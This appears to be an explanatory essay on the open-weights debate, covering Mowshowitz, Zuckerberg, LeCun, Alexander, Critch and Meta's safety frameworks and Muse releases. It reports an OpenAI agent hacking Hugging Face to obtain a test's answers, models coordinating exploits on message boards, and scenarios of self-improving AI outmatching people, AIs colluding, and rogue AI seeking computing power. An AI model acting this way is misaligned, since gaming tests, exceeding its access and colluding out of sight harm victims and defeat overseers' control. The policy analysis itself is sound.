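Supporters of open weights can point out that a leading closed developer lost control of its models and that the victim, Hugging Face, needed an open model to investigate. Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #181* (2026) that Hugging Face had needed an open model only because it refused on principle to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for trusted partners. Such programmes could give defenders access without giving it to everyone,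 but they are of little use to a victim that has not joined before an attack.

Opponents of open weights can point out that OpenAI could still shut down its rogue model. Mowshowitz quoted a reporter's summary of remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which Altman said the model had been permanently deactivated. No developer could do that to a model whose weights had been published. But being able to switch off a model helps only when the developer notices the danger. Mowshowitz himself wrote that OpenAI had kept training its models for months while they used message boards to coordinate exploits.

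### Zuckerberg's 2026 essay

Zuckerberg returned to the subject that summer, first with *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. On 10 August he published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. He now argued that safety depends on a "balance of power". One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, he wrote, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses. He cited Hugging Face as having used open models to patch vulnerabilities, although the published accounts describe the company using one to analyse the attack.

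In 2024, Zuckerberg's argument about defenders relied on everyone having similar models and defenders having more computing power. He later wrote that defenders would sometimes have more advanced models as well as more computing power, and proposed that companies give the government partly trained versions before release. This partly answers Mowshowitz's earlier objection that defenders need better tools.

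Mowshowitz liked the proposal for early access but thought a few weeks' head start was far too short to protect critical systems. Zuckerberg warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead, though he acknowledged that a longer delay might be wise when America's lead was large.

Zuckerberg proposed limiting biological risks by controlling dangerous materials, approving treatments faster and changing course if harmful cases appeared. Mowshowitz objected that this approach treats a risk as negligible because nobody can measure it. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found no explanation of how the plan would handle an engineered pandemic. Changing course would also come too late for weights already published.

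Zuckerberg now discussed loss of control at length, arguing that many AI systems with different owners would check one another. But he acknowledged that a system able to improve itself might use its computing power so efficiently that it outmatched everyone else combined, even if they had more hardware. His answer was to make sure that people directed most of the world's AI towards their own goals.

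Mowshowitz replied that this plan would fail even if every AI obeyed its owner, because people who let their AI act alone would outcompete those who kept making the decisions themselves. He also quoted Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who asked why a balance of power would help if the AI systems joined forces against people.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, took neither side. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers learned to make closed models safe, that gap would give those models time to warn people and prepare defences against dangerous open ones. He was more worried about criminals and terrorists, but expected their first successes to be small enough for governments to react before a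 catastrophe. He therefore preferred to wait rather than spend political effort on a ban.

Mowshowitz also thought smaller disasters would probably come first. He was less confident that people would respond in time, and thought the reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggested that they would wait until somebody was seriously hurt. Alexander acknowledged that waiting was also dangerous because biological attacks are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone attempted one.

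## Is there a model too dangerous to release, and would Meta hold it back?

Mowshowitz accepted Meta's releases up to Llama 3.1 because he thought the models were too weak to do serious harm. His case against releasing weights depends on later models being much stronger and on Meta publishing them anyway. LeCun doubts that language models will ever become that strong. Meta's stated policy changed several times between 2024 and 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the company would hold back a dangerous model.

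### Why LeCun is not worried

LeCun thinks people wrongly expect intelligent machines to want power. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the claim that AI research threatens humanity's existence. He has also proposed machines that can act only to meet objectives people give them, within built-in safety limits.

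LeCun has kept campaigning for open AI since leaving Meta in November 2025. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) contains a transcript of his keynote at the 2026 UN Open Source Week. He said that language models mainly store facts and repeat them at the right time, except in programming and mathematics, where they can invent a little because a computer can check the results. He thought AI could barely improve itself in any other field. He noted that models can pass the bar exam but nobody has a household robot, and he did not expect human-level intelligence within two or three years.

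LeCun called the dangers of hacking and biological weapons "very widely overstated". He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He was more afraid that people would soon get nearly all their information through assistants owned by a few American and Chinese companies. He argued that every AI system is biased, so people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

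He had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to help build a shared global model, but "that didn't quite fly". He and colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open AI, then started Project Tapestry. Institutions around the world would train one model together, exchanging only weights and keeping their data and computers to themselves. Anyone could then fine-tune the model for a particular country or group.

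### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz thinks most supporters of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable. In July 2026 he called that "fair enough" but wished they would say it openly. When an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that nobody could consistently expect human-level AI and favour open source, Mowshowitz called this an overstatement, because someone could support open models up to a certain level. But he said nobody could want to publish human-level AI itself and also wish humanity well.

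Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Zuckerberg's newspaper essay that month, joking that by "superintelligence" Zuckerberg meant roughly "cool smart glasses". The complaint fits Zuckerberg's August essay less well, since that essay discusses AI that improves itself. In April 2024, Mowshowitz had suspected that he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which abilities would make a model unwise to release. He thought this was all the more reason for Zuckerberg to name them.

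LeCun's plan for keeping AI under control is weaker when the weights are public, because anyone can change the AI's objectives. Mowshowitz wrote that the first concrete proposal he saw for Llama 3.1 was to recreate Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. He remarked that an "actively misaligned model" seemed like the natural first thing to make. The project was probably harmless given Llama 3.1's limited capabilities, but it shows that some users will remove a developer's limits for fun.

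LeCun's exception for programming also weakens his reassurance. Breaking into computers is largely a programming task, and an attacker can quickly check whether an attempt has worked. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was trying to get the answers to a test, and it needed no wish to dominate anyone. The printing press is a poor comparison for such an agent, because a press cannot act on what it prints. LeCun's doubts are more reassuring about biological weapons, because someone still has to make them in a laboratory. But a model that mostly recalls facts could help that person.

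### How safe is an open 4-level model?

Mowshowitz came closest to putting numbers on the danger in April 2024, while Meta was still training the largest Llama 3.1. He estimated the direct safety of releasing the weights of a "4-level" model, one about as capable as GPT-4. He put it between 99% and 99.9% if the alternative was that nobody ever released such a model, and above 99.9% if the alternative was that other developers released similar ones anyway.

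If his estimate is read as the chance of serious harm, it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 when compared with having no open model of that level. It is below 1 in 1,000 when compared with other companies publishing theirs, and only this second figure is an estimate of marginal risk.

A government deciding whether to allow such models should compare releasing them with not releasing them. A company that cannot influence its rivals can reasonably compare its model with theirs. But if every company does this, each can call its own contribution negligible even though the total danger could grow tenfold or more. Meta was the best-known publisher of open models at the time, so its choices probably influenced other companies.

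The numbers are rough judgements. Mowshowitz did not derive them or define the harm he had in mind. They also leave out indirect dangers, which he thought were the main ones. For example, he expected a strong open model to push OpenAI and others to move faster, perhaps at the expense of safety checks.

He also saw a benefit in finding society's weak points early. If a 4-level model caused trouble, people would have time to adjust and could decide not to release a stronger one. This is a reasonable argument for accepting a small risk.

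### The Llama 4 prediction

When Llama 2 came out in 2023, Mowshowitz said the release he worried about was Llama 4. He repeated this in April 2024. He thought Llama 4 would probably be fine too, but he was not confident. That July he presumed its largest version would be big enough for SB 1047 to cover.

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. In his review, *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that he had never seen such a negative reaction to a new model. Maverick solved about 4% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and none in the harder ARC-AGI-2. A version of Maverick ranked second on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but it was not the version Meta released. Mowshowitz now counted Meta among the companies whose claims about their models he did not trust.

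One reader of the review used the usual rule of thumb to calculate that Meta had trained Maverick with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the total for Llama 3.1. Maverick has 400 billion weights, but it is divided into parts called experts and uses only 17 billion weights for each of the 22 trillion tokens it was trained on. Even Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model that Meta had announced but not released, came to only 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half the level in SB 1047.

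Mowshowitz presumed that Scout and Maverick were too weak to cause new kinds of trouble, at least without Behemoth. He had used a version number to stand for a level of ability that Meta then failed to reach. In July 2026 he admitted more broadly that open models, from any developer, become dangerous at a higher level of ability than he had expected.

The admission counts against Mowshowitz's judgment of timing, but not against his principle that some models are too dangerous to publish. He never specified the level at which a model becomes too dangerous, so he can say of any harmless release that models have not reached it yet. His 2026 forecast that open models would match Anthropic's Mythos within about a year is easier to check.

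### Critch's middle position

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had looked forward to Llama 3.1 and praised its release. According to Mowshowitz, he also warned that publishing a frontier model would soon become irresponsible and dangerous. Mowshowitz contrasted him with Zuckerberg, who seemed not to recognise any point at which that would be true.

Critch and Mowshowitz differed more over what to do before then. In April 2024 Mowshowitz summarised Critch's proposal as making sure society could withstand anything a released model could do. The first step would be to secure large computing centres so that a rogue AI could not get the computing power it needed. Mowshowitz thought this would be much harder than keeping the weights private, because an AI could spread its work across many personal computers and even phones.

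Mowshowitz compared the choice to the one a country faces as a pandemic approaches, when it can let the disease spread, try to manage it, or suppress it at the start. He wrote that governments had tried to manage Covid-19 and that it "did not go great". He preferred to suppress dangerous open models before anyone released them, and thought this would be quite practical if Zuckerberg was right that energy shortages would soon hold AI back.

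Mowshowitz underrated one advantage of Critch's approach, which is that defences also help against stolen models and those that foreign companies publish, while a limit on Meta does not. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and Mowshowitz himself thought two options remained, one of which was to fix vulnerable software in time.

### What Meta promised to withhold

In his April 2024 interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. He also said that Meta did not give away its products, which is a commercial limit on openness. Mowshowitz judged him strongly committed to open source "but not without limit", and complained that Zuckerberg kept avoiding questions about which dangers would change his mind.

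Three months later, Mowshowitz thought the conditions had disappeared. Zuckerberg now sounded to him like a "True Believer on a mission", as LeCun did, and Mowshowitz saw every reason to think Meta would keep releasing models until somebody stopped it. But he also hoped this was sales talk. He wrote that Zuckerberg was launching an open model and had little reason to express doubts until he decided to hold one back.

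Meta set written limits in its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing one it rated "critical". In a letter that July, Zuckerberg promised to be careful about which models Meta opened. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* went further and described this as a decision to stop releasing the most advanced models on safety grounds.

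Meta revised its rules in April 2026. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that Meta has identified. For example, a model would get this rating if it broke all the way through a realistic corporate network in at least one of ten attempts without setting off standard defences. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate".

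The new rules answer some of Mowshowitz's complaints about earlier testing. Meta's testers typically assess a model before safeguards are added, and they consider how people might enhance it. For hacking, they ask how much cheaper or faster an attack becomes than it would be without any frontier AI. Meta also tests comparable models, but because the comparison is with no frontier AI at all, it could not excuse a dangerous release merely because an equally dangerous model was already public.

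The rules are less clear about what happens when Meta publishes the weights of a high-risk model. Several of the protections against hacking, including identity checks, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, work only on a service the developer controls. For biology, Meta gives the example of a model that must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one test, and 40% of the time under typical attacks. Someone with the weights could train those refusals away. If Meta accounts for this, it could almost never publish the weights of a model it rated high-risk before adding safeguards. The limit would restrict Meta much less if it treats refusals as lasting protection.

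### The Muse models

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing its weights. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. Meta announced the revised framework and a safety report on the new model the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would resume releasing "some" open models now that its new AI division was up and running. That suggests reorganisation was at least part of the reason for the pause. The first of these models was Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might have commercial motives for releasing open models again, since its recent models had fallen behind and it wanted to reassure investors.

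On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. It can run at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. But Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

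Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta from Scale AI to help lead its new division, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson paraphrased this from a Bloomberg report, so Wang's exact meaning is uncertain. "Security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's technology from theft, and "performance" is not obviously a safety reason. Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and was glad that foreigners would adopt its principles.

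These decisions show that Mowshowitz was wrong if he meant that Meta would publish every strong model until a government intervened. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private for six months and then withheld Muse Wonder's, although the United States had not banned open weights. But his main fear was that Meta would publish a dangerous model, and these decisions don't rule that out, because Meta could have made them for purely commercial reasons. Muse Spark powers the Meta AI assistant, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta did not give away its products.

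Withholding Muse Wonder's weights is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's earlier argument that closing models achieves little because China will steal them. His August essay said the most dangerous scenario was leading developers "keeping them for themselves". The decision is more consistent with that essay than it first appears, because Meta launched the model and withheld only the weights.

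The safety evidence for Muse Spark Open is incomplete. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model had met its thresholds for release. It did not say there whether its testers had removed the model's refusals or retrained it for harmful tasks. Meta encouraged developers to customise the model, which could undo the extra safety training. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report only "soon".

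In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He proposed that Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This would take the final decision away from the executives who approve releases under the April framework. But Zuckerberg would still control the company, and as its controlling shareholder he could replace directors who refused him.
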